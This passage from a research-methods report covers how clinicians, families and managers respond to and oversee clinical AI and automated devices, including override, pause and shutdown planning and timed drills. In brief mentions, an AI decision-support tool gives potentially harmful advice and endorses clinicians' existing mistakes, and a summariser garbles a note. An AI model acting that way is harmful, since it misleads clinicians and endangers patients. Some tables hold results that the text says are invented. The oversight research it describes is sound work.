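| **Safe advice** (definitely or mostly) | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| **Neutral advice** | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| **Unsafe advice** (somewhat or clearly) | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **All alerts** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |
| Response judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Response judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

In 487 of the 716 unjustified responses (68%), the clinician had followed part of the alert's advice rather than dismissing it. Training that only urged staff to stop ignoring alerts would not address these cases. An ordinary override count would miss them too, because it has no category for partial compliance.

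Clinicians showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the safe ones. There were only 42 unsafe alerts, so the true rejection rate for these could plausibly be from 27% to 56%. But clinicians followed 25 of the 42 at least in part, which is a reason not to make the red alert a hard stop.

The panel based its "unjustified" judgements on records. A clinician may have left out part of the advice because the patient could not afford a test or had already refused it, without recording the reason. An "unjustified" response also did not necessarily harm the patient. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool, so these responses are closer to what clinicians do when nobody is ranking them.

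The pattern seemed worse with the first version of AI Consult. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had asked for its longest form of advice. Clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of these visits. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and the harmful part appeared in the final notes in 67 of those (58%), but clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice.

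That contrast is probably exaggerated. Clinicians had to change an existing plan to benefit from good advice, but harmful advice sometimes required no change, because in many of the most serious cases the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the notes. Those clinicians may have carried on with their plan, falsely reassured by the software. This is still dangerous, but the remedy is to check the original plan better rather than to warn clinicians against following the AI.

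### How clinicians experienced the tool

Clinicians liked AI Consult far more consistently than they acted on it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers the first version from February to October 2024, using logs from all 16 clinics and interviews and group discussions with 42 staff. The share of visits in which clinicians used the tool rose from 4% to 47%. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. In the safety review, which overlapped with part of this period, clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits.

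Several explanations fit both figures. Clinicians may have approved of advice that confirmed their plans, and 20 of the interviewees described the tool as a complement to their own thinking. Clinicians may also have valued suggestions they could not carry out, some of which involved drugs unavailable in Kenya or tests their clinics rarely did. And people who disliked a response may not have rated it.

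In the interviews, clinicians also described problems that were not visible in the ratings. Poor internet connections delayed the tool's advice. Nine clinicians thought the tool might lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague. Seven said they were sceptical or afraid at first, including of being replaced, but that this eased with training and support from colleagues. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, and Obong’o and colleagues warn that overconfidence can stop people asking for help they need. The second version checked every visit, which removed the choice to skip it.

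These interviews cannot explain the responses to the 1,000 red alerts, because removing the choice also changed the experience. In 2024, the clinician decided when to ask for advice and did not have to deal with a pop-up before seeing the next patient. The study still missing would show clinicians their own red alerts within a few days, point out which part of the advice they had left out, and ask why. An answer such as "the drug was out of stock" calls for a different change from "I only wanted the pop-up to go away".

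## Studying the experience of families

Families differ greatly in how much control they have over pause and override mechanisms. A parent may have to take over when a child's insulin system stops at night, while a nursing home resident's daughter can only ask someone to look into a delayed dose. Researchers should decide what to ask a family, and how to ask it, based on what the family can do when the system acts.

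| Family's position | Example | What to ask | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operates the system at home** | A mother takes over when her son's insulin system stops | What did you have to do, and how much sleep did you lose? | Night-time log, home visit, separate interviews with parent and child, a device-specific scale |
| **Receives alerts from a distance** | A son at work learns that his mother has not gone back to bed | What could you tell from the alert, and what could you do about it? | Two-week diary, interviews with carer and patient, a caregiver-burden scale |
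| **Has no control** | A daughter hears that the nursing home's AI has held her father's painkiller | Did you know what had happened, and could you get anyone to check? | Interview soon after the event, records of requests for review, a survey that includes families who never made one |

The same parent can have different roles in a single day, operating the system at breakfast and receiving its alerts while the child is at school.

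### Logs, home visits and scales

A night-time log has to be short because a parent may fill it in at 3 am. It needs the time of the alarm, what the parent did and when they got back to bed. The device's record can supply the glucose readings. Parents should also tick a box on nights without alarms, or researchers can't tell whether a blank entry means that there was no alarm or that the parent was too tired to write.

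Home visits reveal obstacles that families have stopped noticing. If a system works only when its phone is within a few metres of the child, and the family charges the phone in the kitchen, a visitor may see within minutes why the signal drops at night. But visits usually take place in the daytime, so they can only supplement the log.

INSPIRE, a device-specific scale for automated insulin delivery that Weissberg-Benchell and colleagues published in 2019, has separate versions for young people, adults, parents and partners. General caregiver-burden scales, such as the 22-question Zarit Burden Interview widely used with relatives of people with dementia, cover the strain of caring as a whole. A daughter's score on a general scale may barely change when a new fall detector starts waking her twice a week, because her mother's illness accounts for most of the strain. Researchers should therefore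 add direct questions about the alarms.

### How an insulin system stops and hands back control

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, and too much can push it low enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. An automated system links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and an algorithm adjusts the dose. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning someone still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

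The Medtronic 670G, the first such system on the market, adjusts its background dose every five minutes. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, a review of these devices, the pump can stop insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose reaches a preset low, then restart by itself when glucose recovers. The family does not need to do anything unless the sensor is wrong. If a sleeping child lies on the sensor, the pressure can produce a falsely low reading, and the pump withholds insulin that the child needs.

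A hand-back requires more of the family. The 670G can leave automatic mode if, for instance, someone misses a calibration or the sensor readings become unreliable. It then gives a fixed background dose for up to 90 minutes before returning to preset rates, like an ordinary pump. From then on, the parents have to correct high glucose themselves until they restore automatic mode, which may require a finger-prick test in the middle of the night.

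### What parents and children report

Parents in the published studies mostly describe relief. For *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system*, Rankin, Kimbell and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 adolescents and 21 parents in the UK after at least a year with a hybrid closed-loop system. Parents worried less about food because the system would correct for a miscounted meal, and they let their children do more without supervision. None of the adolescents said their parents restricted sugary food. The review *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* describes another study in which parents had become more willing to allow school trips and sleepovers.

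Arguments about equipment had partly replaced the arguments about food. Several parents told Rankin's team that they had to nag their children to charge the handset, keep it nearby, and calibrate and replace the sensor. One mother felt she was constantly nagging her son. Some adolescents avoided activities such as swimming because other people would see the devices. A rating of the system's effect on glucose would not capture either problem.

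Rankin and colleagues interviewed parents and adolescents separately, which made it easier for teenagers to complain about nagging and for parents to admit to it. The families had received eight to ten hours of training and a 24-hour helpline, and all had kept using the system for a year. Families with less support may find the system harder to use, and the interviews did not capture why some families gave up early.

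Very young children cannot manage a system themselves, so their parents do nearly all the work. In *Reduced burden of diabetes and improved quality of life*, Musolino, Dovc and colleagues (2019) surveyed the parents or other carers of 20 children aged one to seven after two three-week periods of use. Eighteen of the 20 worried less about their child's glucose, and 18 had less trouble sleeping. The median total score was 28 out of 30.

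That near-perfect score came from six questions, none of which mentioned alarms. In their answers to the open questions, some carers called the alarms "a curse" and others "a blessing". Some wanted to be able to override the system or suggest a different action. The questionnaire had not been validated, there was no control group, and four of the 24 enrolled families did not return it, including one that had withdrawn from the trial. The text and the results table also differ on whether one carer found the system more work than it was worth or chose the middle option.

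A control between full automation and a complete stop might suit the parents who wanted to intervene. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that needs no carbohydrate counts and has a "Boost" button that temporarily increases insulin and an "Ease Off" button that reduces it, while the algorithm keeps running. Several of the 11 adults interviewed had worried about giving up control, and one carried his old pump for the first couple of weeks. All of them trusted the system after eight weeks. But they were deciding about their own bodies, and parents may take longer to trust a machine with their child's body.

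### People who stopped using the Medtronic 670G

The review *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the 670G's automatic mode after 12 months, and 30% of children after six. The main reasons were sensor error alerts, too many alarms, and the work of calibrations and finger-prick tests. The 670G required a calibration every 12 hours, or about 730 a year, plus more when the pump prompted for them. Users also complained that the pump kept forcing them out of automatic mode.

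Besides stopping, people may use a system only part of the time or never start. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* reports that some groups, particularly younger ones, were using the automatic mode only half the time by six months. In one diverse group of adults, 31% never switched it on. If that figure and the 33% who stopped applied to the same 100 people, 31 would never start and 23 of the other 69 would stop, leaving 46 users after a year. A study that recruited only current users would then exclude more than half of the people who had received the device.

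The percentages do not show how many people stopped because of forced exits. Others stopped because of supply problems, discomfort or disappointing results, and one person may have had several reasons. To separate these reasons, researchers could count each family's forced exits in the first three months, then interview both families who stop and families who continue despite many exits. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* suggests that early exits could help clinics identify families in difficulty. A nurse could then phone after a fortnight with many exits, before the family stops using the system.

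People also stop using simpler equipment because of its alarms. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, a study of children with glucose sensors, seven of the 25 who stopped using them did so mainly because of excessive alarms.

Medtronic's next system, the 780G, has an adjustable glucose target and gives correction doses automatically. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports on a trial in adolescents and young adults that compared it directly with the 670G. The 780G kept glucose in the target range for more of the time and gave fewer alerts, with similar time spent too low.

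People seem to stay in automatic mode longer with newer systems. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* cites large user datasets in which the median time in automatic mode was over 80% for the 780G and several competitors. Even at 80%, a family is without automation for about 34 hours a week, and it matters a great deal whether those hours fall at night. People who have stopped using the device may be missing from such data.

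### One child observed for 14 nights

*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026), a case report, shows how a wrong reading can keep a family awake. The report covers a selected 14-day period in the care of a ten-year-old boy with a hybrid system. His carers had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights, typically for one to two hours each time.

Repeatedly, pressure on the sensor produced a falsely low reading, the system reduced or stopped the insulin, and the boy's glucose later rose too high. His carers gave 18 manual corrections over the fortnight. After a correction they often stayed up for another 90 to 120 minutes, because the extra insulin could combine with the system's own doses and cause a real low. They also became less responsive to the repeated alarms, which Altnickel interprets as a sign of alert fatigue.

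The 85.7% figure describes one boy during one selected fortnight, so we cannot use it to estimate how often other parents get up. Without a comparable record from before he had the system, we cannot rule out that his carers were getting up just as often then. His glucose was also steadier with the system than the broken nights suggest. The case is compatible with the survey by Musolino and colleagues, in which most parents had less trouble sleeping than before. A parent who used to get up three times a night and now gets up once would report an improvement and still be tired.

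The report lists 14 low readings, the lowest 39 mg/dL, without separating real lows from false ones. A larger study could ask parents to do a finger-prick test whenever a low alarm wakes them. Researchers could then calculate how many alarms were false and check whether parents respond more slowly after a run of false ones.

### Alerts that reach relatives at a distance

A relative who gets an alert while in another building often cannot check whether it is true. Suppose a woman living alone falls twice a year, and her fall detector catches both falls but also raises one false alarm a week. Of the year's 54 alarms, 52 (96%) are false, and her son has to decide each time whether to leave work.

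In one common kind of story, the family or the patient gives up on a detector. Joseph (2025), in the opinion article *Designing for dignity*, describes an older woman in a Californian pilot whose fall detector kept raising false alarms. Social services visited her unannounced, she felt watched and powerless, and the detector was eventually switched off, though Joseph doesn't say by whom. Joseph cites two references for the story, but one is about improving fall detection by recognising how people walk, and the other is about housing insecurity among older patients in California. Neither appears to report on the pilot, and without an identifiable source the story is an illustration rather than evidence.

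*Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* (Spann, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from better-documented interviews with 16 people in Scotland who combined paid work with caring for someone with dementia. One person with dementia had a bed sensor that alerted a call centre if they were out of bed too long. Frequent false alarms interrupted the carer's work and reduced the carer's trust in the device. Once, rescue workers woke the person in the middle of the night, which the carer described as traumatic.

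Getting such a device fixed can be hard because nobody is clearly responsible for it. Another carer explained that the council prescribes the equipment, a supplier provides it and contractors maintain it, with little communication between them. Researchers should therefore ask relatives how they felt about a false alarm, and also whom they called and how long the repair took.

The carers wanted confirmation that their relative had received a visit or taken their medicine. Many suggested GPS trackers, although none had used one. Some who had cameras liked being able to check on their relative within seconds, while others considered cameras too invasive. Spann and colleagues first asked which parts of combining work and care were hardest, so that carers would not limit their answers to technology they already knew. However, the interviews date from 2019, and newer detectors may produce fewer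 false alarms or cause different problems.

Families also have views on AI monitoring before they have tried it. Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, spoke to 30 family caregivers of hospice patients with dementia and nine hospice staff in the United States. Caregivers thought alerts about subtle changes could help when they were away, but two stressed that a human should check the AI's judgement. One staff member worried that software would take a confused patient's remark as evidence of abuse. Staff also feared that if an algorithm identified patients for hospice, families would think the doctors had given up.

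The interviews mostly record reactions to hypothetical examples. About half the participants had never knowingly used AI, and 77% of the caregivers had a university degree. Designers can use the interviews to decide what to test, such as an alert that goes to a nurse before it reaches the family, but the interviews can't show whether that alert would make a daughter calmer or keep her awake waiting for the nurse to call.

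### How often families call for a review under Martha's Rule

England has unusually good data on what happens when hospital patients' families can demand a review. Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021, lets patients, families and staff call for an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. The rule is a useful precedent for the reviews that families can request in the nursing home, although it applies to care in general and does not let anyone pause an AI.

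NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

| Who called | Calls | Share of all calls | Calls that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 72% | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 14% | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 14% | 60% |
| **All** | **13,481** | **100%** | **32%** |

Families make most of the calls, but they seldom use the right. There was roughly one call per 1,270 admissions in March 2026, based on 1,180 calls that month and about 1.5 million admissions in a typical month. The rate must be higher where the service is available, since many wards had not introduced it. Use is growing quickly. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July and more than 19,000 in total. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven NHS trusts received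 only 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no extra clinical staff.

The 71% of family calls that did not concern acute deterioration should not be treated as false alarms. Of all such calls, including those from patients and staff, 37% raised another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a medication problem, and another 37% were about communication. A daughter's complaint that nobody explained a hold would likewise be useful to the nursing home, even if the hold was right.

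Of the calls about acute deterioration, 13% led to the patient moving to more intensive or specialist care, and another 45% led to some other change in treatment. In 81% of the cases with an early warning score recorded before the call, the score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature, would not have triggered a review. More than two-thirds of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. Families and staff had evidently noticed things that the score did not reflect, although doctors might have noticed some of them a few hours later without the call. NHS England advises against using these figures to compare the calls with the score.

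The records provide less information about who feels able to call. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas made up 25.8% of the acute calls and 21.3% of hospital care episodes, so calling does not seem to be limited to the well-off. Patients from "other" ethnic groups were under-represented (2.0% of calls against 2.9% of episodes). Only 4% of the acute calls since June 2025 concerned patients whose recorded language was not English, but NHS England has no comparison figure for language. It also collects these details only for calls that reviewers classed as acute deterioration, so a group could be under-represented because its members call less often or because reviewers class fewer of their calls as acute.

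More publicity can change what people use a right for. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse who answers the calls at one NHS trust writes that an earlier local version received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a patient. The nurse says more callers now complain about waiting times and other matters outside the service's purpose. This is only one account, but the service is still expanding. *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) announced one extension in June, and all emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028.

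If a nursing home receives no requests for review in three months, families may be satisfied, afraid of annoying the staff, or unaware that they can ask. The home's survey should therefore ask whether families know about their right to request a review, whether they have ever wanted to use it, and what stopped them. The survey should be available in the languages that families speak at home.

### Consent and answers on a patient's behalf

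Some of the people most affected by these systems cannot consent to a study or answer its questions. For young children, parents give consent and researchers seek the child's own agreement (assent) where possible, as Musolino and colleagues did. A five-year-old who cannot understand a trial can still describe her experience of it, for example by saying that she hates wearing the pump.

For most research in England and Wales with adults who lack the capacity to consent, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires researchers to consult somebody who knows the participant, often a relative. This person advises on what the participant would have wanted but does not consent on the participant's behalf. If the participant shows in any way that they want to stop, the researchers must withdraw them. A resident who keeps pulling off a sensor may be showing this, so researchers should look for such signs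 at every visit. Joseph recommends similar regular check-ins for the monitoring itself, as well as scheduled pauses in it and private areas such as bathrooms.

Relatives often answer for a patient without making clear whose view they are giving. A researcher can separate the relative's own view from her account of the patient's by asking a daughter, "What do you think of the sensor?" and then, "What do you think your father would say about it?" It also helps to ask what she has seen him do, because a report that he puts a towel over the sensor is better evidence than a statement that he doesn't like it.

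The nursing home can test how well relatives predict residents' answers. Suppose a painkiller is on hold, and 20 residents can say whether they would rather have it immediately or wait for a pharmacist to check it. Fourteen choose to have it immediately. If 15 of the 20 relatives predict correctly, they are right 75% of the time. But guessing "immediately" for every resident would be right 70% of the time, so the relatives' knowledge adds little. Relatives' predictions for residents who cannot speak would also deserve caution, possibly more, because illness may have changed those residents' preferences.

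### When relative and patient disagree

Relatives tend to care more about safety, while patients care more about privacy or independence. Many of the carers who spoke to Spann and colleagues felt this conflict. Even frequent phone calls to check on someone could make them feel patronised. One carer decided against a door alarm for fear it would frighten the person with dementia. Spann and colleagues did not interview the people with dementia, so their side of these disagreements comes from their carers.

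Researchers should interview the person receiving care and their relative separately whenever they can, and promise not to pass on what either says unless someone is in danger. They should then keep the two answers paired. If ten mothers dislike a bedroom camera and their ten daughters like it, reporting that "50% of participants approve" hides a disagreement in every family. The pairs would also show whether disagreement is less common where the mother can switch the camera off herself.

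Researchers can describe a disagreement, but they should not settle it by counting votes. A mother who can decide for herself may refuse a camera, however worried her daughter is. If she can no longer decide, whoever decides for her should consider her earlier wishes and how she reacts to the camera now.

### Families who do not know that an AI is involved

A daughter who has never heard of the nursing home's AI cannot say whether its holds feel supportive or burdensome. She may blame a nurse for a tablet the AI delayed, or thank the nurse for a mistake the AI caught. In the study by Oh and colleagues, one caregiver thought people probably encounter AI without knowing it and called that "the dangerous part". A music therapist wanted patients and families to be told explicitly about the AI and, ideally, to have a choice. A family that discovers a hidden system may react more strongly than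 these two participants, who were not describing such a discovery.

The researcher should start interviews with these families by asking about events, such as "Have any of your father's medicines been late this month?" and "What did staff tell you about it?" She can then ask how the daughter thinks the home decides to hold a dose. If the first question mentions an AI, the researcher cannot find out whether the daughter already knew about it.

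Families should not first learn from an interview that software has been checking a parent's medicines, so the home should inform every family before researchers contact them. Once families are informed, it is too late to measure how many were unaware. The home could therefore include the question about held doses in a short survey, write to all families about the AI a few days later, and repeat the question after a month. The letter should name someone who can explain a particular hold, because a daughter who has just learned why her father waited for his painkiller will probably want to know whether it could happen again.

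## Studying managers and the power to switch a system off

A nurse can override a hold that delays a resident's painkiller, but only a manager can change the rule that caused it. Managers and other administrative staff decide how sensitive a system is, who may overrule it and when to switch it off. They seldom encounter holds themselves, so they learn about them mostly from reports.

Suppose the nursing home belongs to a company with six homes that all use the same AI. The table shows how its administrative staff might use their powers.

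| Power | Example | What reassures the manager | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Set thresholds** | The company's director of care makes the AI hold more doses | The monthly report shows more errors caught | Nurses with more holds, residents who wait |
| **Grant override rights** | Only permanent nurses may override holds on opioids | Fewer people can make a dangerous exception | An agency nurse at night, a resident in pain |
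| **Review overrides** | A manager reads every reason that nurses enter | Every override has a written reason | Nurses, who write more to protect themselves |
| **Pause** | A home manager suspends the AI on one wing | The faulty holds stop | Nurses, who check those doses unaided |
| **Shut down** | The director switches the AI off in all six homes | Nobody can accuse the company of running a faulty system | Staff in the homes where it was working |

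In the month of logs, the home's AI held 300 doses, and 75 of those holds were justified. Suppose the director responds to an accidental double dose by raising the number of holds to 600, and 15 of the extra 300 are justified. Her report now shows 90 wrong doses flagged. If nurses still heed 60% of justified holds, they prevent nine more wrong doses a month but face 285 more unnecessary interruptions, or about 32 for each dose prevented. If they start reading the holds less carefully, that gain could disappear.

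An alert is also harder to reject once a superior has acted on it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada nurse, Adam Hart, who was listening to an ambulance report when a sepsis flag appeared for the patient. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to take the patient to a room immediately. Rejecting the flag would also have meant disagreeing with the charge nurse. Some nurses have no formal way to disagree with a score. In a union survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses at sites with automated risk scores said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement.

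### Planning the shutdown before launch

In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reports that some American health systems now design the kill switch before a tool goes live. Bruce spoke to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other technology leaders. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a Duke University white paper, sets out what a plan for switching a tool off should contain. It draws on a workshop and discussions with health systems, developers and regulators.

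Joyce and colleagues found that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking. They advise the team that will run a tool to set safety thresholds before launch, decide how to pause or disable the tool if it crosses one, and prepare a substitute workflow so that care continues while the tool is off. The plan must also name the people who carry out each task and the person who makes the final safety decisions, and the organisation must update the names when people change jobs. A separate governance team should review the plan, if possible sharing no members with the team that runs the tool. This advice is sensible, but they did not test whether hospitals with such plans stop faulty tools any sooner.

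Health systems also describe raising a tool's autonomy in steps. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*, an account of a July 2026 panel, cites WellSpan Health, whose AI assistant handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. A person reviews every interaction before the assistant moves to greater autonomy. If each review took three minutes, a month's calls would need 7,000 hours, or about 44 full-time staff. Executives may find this level of review reassuring, but researchers should ask the reviewers how closely they still read after a hundred calls in a day.

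The errors can be easy to miss. At Intermountain Health, a summarising tool turned a nurse's note about housekeeping in a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Researchers should also ask what result would make WellSpan reduce the assistant's autonomy again, because a plan that only covers increases in autonomy offers little protection.

CommonSpirit Health, a system with 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee that has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. Stopping one of the system's 260 active tools would be a harder test of the committee's power than rejecting a proposal, because staff may already depend on the tool.

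### Why Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a model from the records company Epic that warned staff about possible sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, causing spurious alerts. The hospital's AI governing committee, chaired by one of the paper's authors, made the decision.

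*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, so a manager who watched only the total number of alerts would have underestimated the change. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

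The hospital probably lost little by switching off the alerts. A separate evaluation there, using records from before the pandemic, found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Over about ten months, it flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, so at most about four patients a week could have benefited from the alerts in ordinary times. The committee did not have this published estimate in April 2020, and most managers who consider a shutdown will not have one either. A hospital could produce an estimate by running each tool in shadow mode before launch and counting the cases that only the tool catches.

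Managers also withdraw software for reasons other than patient safety. *The Gig Is Up* (Still, 2026) reports that UNC Health in North Carolina abandoned BidShift, a scheduling program, after an outcry on social media. The program would have made nurses compete for extra shifts in an auction. Researchers who study a shutdown should ask who complained, and to whom, as well as what the data showed.

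### The dispute over Timpani

Nurses at HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, have complained about its scheduling software, Timpani, which is still in use. HCA built Timpani with the data company Palantir, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. The software combines staff preferences, skills and scheduling rules, compares millions of possible schedules and proposes the best one for a unit. HCA says more than 130 hospitals use it, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish.

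The complaints are about shifts that nurses cannot get changed. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported in October that nurses at several sites said the software ignored their preferences. In November, El Financiero reported that some had worked six shifts in a row. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a nurse called Susan who spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system and finds nobody.

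HCA presents its nursing leaders as in charge of the schedule. In HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), a director at a Tennessee hospital recalls assuring her team that she would review the schedules for accuracy. The company also says that the scheduling software met 98% of requests for days off. Schlosser, an HCA executive, writes in *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* that an AI tool reduced the time managers spend on scheduling to two or three hours per cycle.

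Both sides could be right. If 7,000 nurses each asked for two days off in a scheduling period, a 98% success rate would still leave 280 refusals. A nurse who had not asked for any of those days off could also work six shifts in a row without having a request refused. And a manager may have permission to change a shift but no spare nurse to fill it. To the nurse, this looks the same as a system nobody can override, but fixing it requires more staff.

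Researchers could separate these explanations by tracing 100 randomly chosen refused requests. For each one, they would find out whom the nurse asked, whether that person could edit the schedule, whether they tried and what stopped them. Researchers would need the same information from before Timpani was introduced or from comparable hospitals without it, because human schedulers refuse requests too.

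Wells and Park listed the AI tools that nurses had identified in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and refined the list with feedback from a workshop. They then examined a patient-monitoring device, Epic's charting software and Timpani in depth. Focus groups can reveal problems that an employer would not publicise, but they cannot show how common those problems are. Susan is a fictional composite of several nurses' experiences, so her week-long search does not show that any one nurse went through all of it.

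The AI Now Institute studies the power of AI companies, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes its health research as "independent, participatory, and action-oriented." Wells and Park argue that technical benchmarks are too narrow a test of AI in nursing. That standpoint helps explain which questions they asked, just as HCA's interest in its own product helps explain why it published the 98% figure.

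National Nurses United, a union that represents nearly 10,000 HCA nurses, says their new contracts give them a say in how the company introduces AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes the union as an unusually forceful critic of workplace AI, though not opposed to all of it. Researchers could check whether nurses have used these contracts to change a scheduling rule.

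### Interviews and documents

To study a shutdown, researchers need to interview people at every level about the same event. NYU's *Scheduling is Everything* is a small precedent, based on interviews with 16 staff nurses and nurse managers about schedules. In the six homes, researchers would interview night nurses, home managers, the director, the technician and the supplier's helpline staff, asking each person alone: "It is 3 am on Sunday and the AI is holding every dose in one home. Who can stop it?" If five people give four different names, the company has found a serious problem before running a drill.

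Someone from outside the company should interview the nurses. In the survey that Advisory Board reports, 60% of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The interviews should also cover who takes part in decisions about the system. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) is an interview with a national nursing leader who wants nurses involved in such decisions.

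Researchers should then compare the answers with the written policy, the software's permission settings, the on-call rota and the supplier's contract. The results here are invented.

| Action | Who may do it under the policy | Whom the software allows | Who can do it at 3 am on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Override one hold** | Any nurse | Any nurse | The nurse on duty |
| **Pause the AI on one wing** | The home manager | The home manager and the technician | The manager, if she hears her phone |
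| **Shut it down in all six homes** | The director | The supplier only | Nobody until the supplier's office opens |

The policy alone would suggest that the director can shut the system down. She would discover otherwise in an emergency.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one together. A facilitator reveals new facts in stages and asks what each person knows, who decides whether to switch the system off, and what the nurses should do without it.

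A good scenario for the company is one in which the AI fails silently. At 10 pm, two homes report that it has held nothing all evening. The supplier insists that the system is working. Then a third home discovers a double dose, while a fourth asks to keep the AI because it has just caught an error.

The first report is weaker evidence than it seems. If each home gives 150 doses in the evening and the AI holds 2% of them, a home will have no holds on about 5% of evenings (0.98¹⁵⁰). On about 3% of evenings, at least two of the six homes will have none. A director who shut the system down each time would do so needlessly about 11 times a year. She could instead ask each home to enter a known wrong dose for a fictional resident and see whether the AI holds it.

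Participants should write down their decisions before discussing them, because if the director speaks first, a junior manager may just agree. The exercise is a cheap way to test judgement and puts no resident at risk. However, it does not test whether managers can find a phone number or remember a password, and people who say they would stop the system may hesitate when they are alone.

### A timed shutdown drill

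A drill tests those practical steps. The company could run it as follows:

1. The director and an outside researcher agree on the scenario and on reasons to call the drill off, such as a medical emergency or a nurse missing from the shift. Staff know that drills happen, but not when.
2. The supplier sets the real stop control to put the AI into shadow mode during the drill. A pharmacist watches the hidden holds and phones the nurse if a dose looks dangerous.
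3. The researcher hands a nurse a card describing the fault and starts the clock. The nurse reports it as she normally would.
4. Once the AI is off, nurses switch to the substitute check, such as a second person comparing each high-risk drug with the chart. Observers record every dose that a resident receives before this check begins.
5. The supplier announces a repair. Staff update the charts, enter a known wrong dose for a fictional resident to test the AI, and restart it.

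The table gives invented results for two drills.

| Measure | Start and end of the timing | Tuesday, 2 pm | Saturday, 8 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to find the responsible person** | From the nurse's report until someone with authority answers | 4 minutes | 38 minutes |
| **Time to stop** | From that answer until all six homes confirm that the AI is off | 3 minutes | 11 minutes |
| **Residents left without cover** | Residents given a dose after the stop but before the substitute check | 6 | 41 |
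| **Time to resume safely** | From the announced repair until the AI passes its test and the charts are complete | 95 minutes | 14 hours |

On Saturday, the faulty AI would have kept running for 49 minutes. If the six homes give 900 doses between 8 pm and 10 pm, they would have given about 370 in that time. A faster stop button could save at most 11 of the 49 minutes, so the company should first put a second authorised person on call. The 41 residents are evidence of a different weakness, which is that nurses learned the AI was off before anyone had told them what to do instead.

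Researchers should measure the restart separately because restarting too hastily can cause new errors. If nurses recorded doses on paper during the shutdown and nobody has entered them into the system, the AI will treat those doses as missed and may allow a second dose. The 14 hours on Saturday could have been spent on careful checking or on waiting for someone to type up the paper charts, so observers should record what staff were doing.

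A few successful drills cannot show that the plan is reliable. Even if staff found the responsible person within ten minutes in all ten drills, they could still fail in up to 26% of emergencies, because a plan with that failure rate would pass ten drills in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company will learn more from the cause of each delay than from the average response time.

### Liability, contracts and blame

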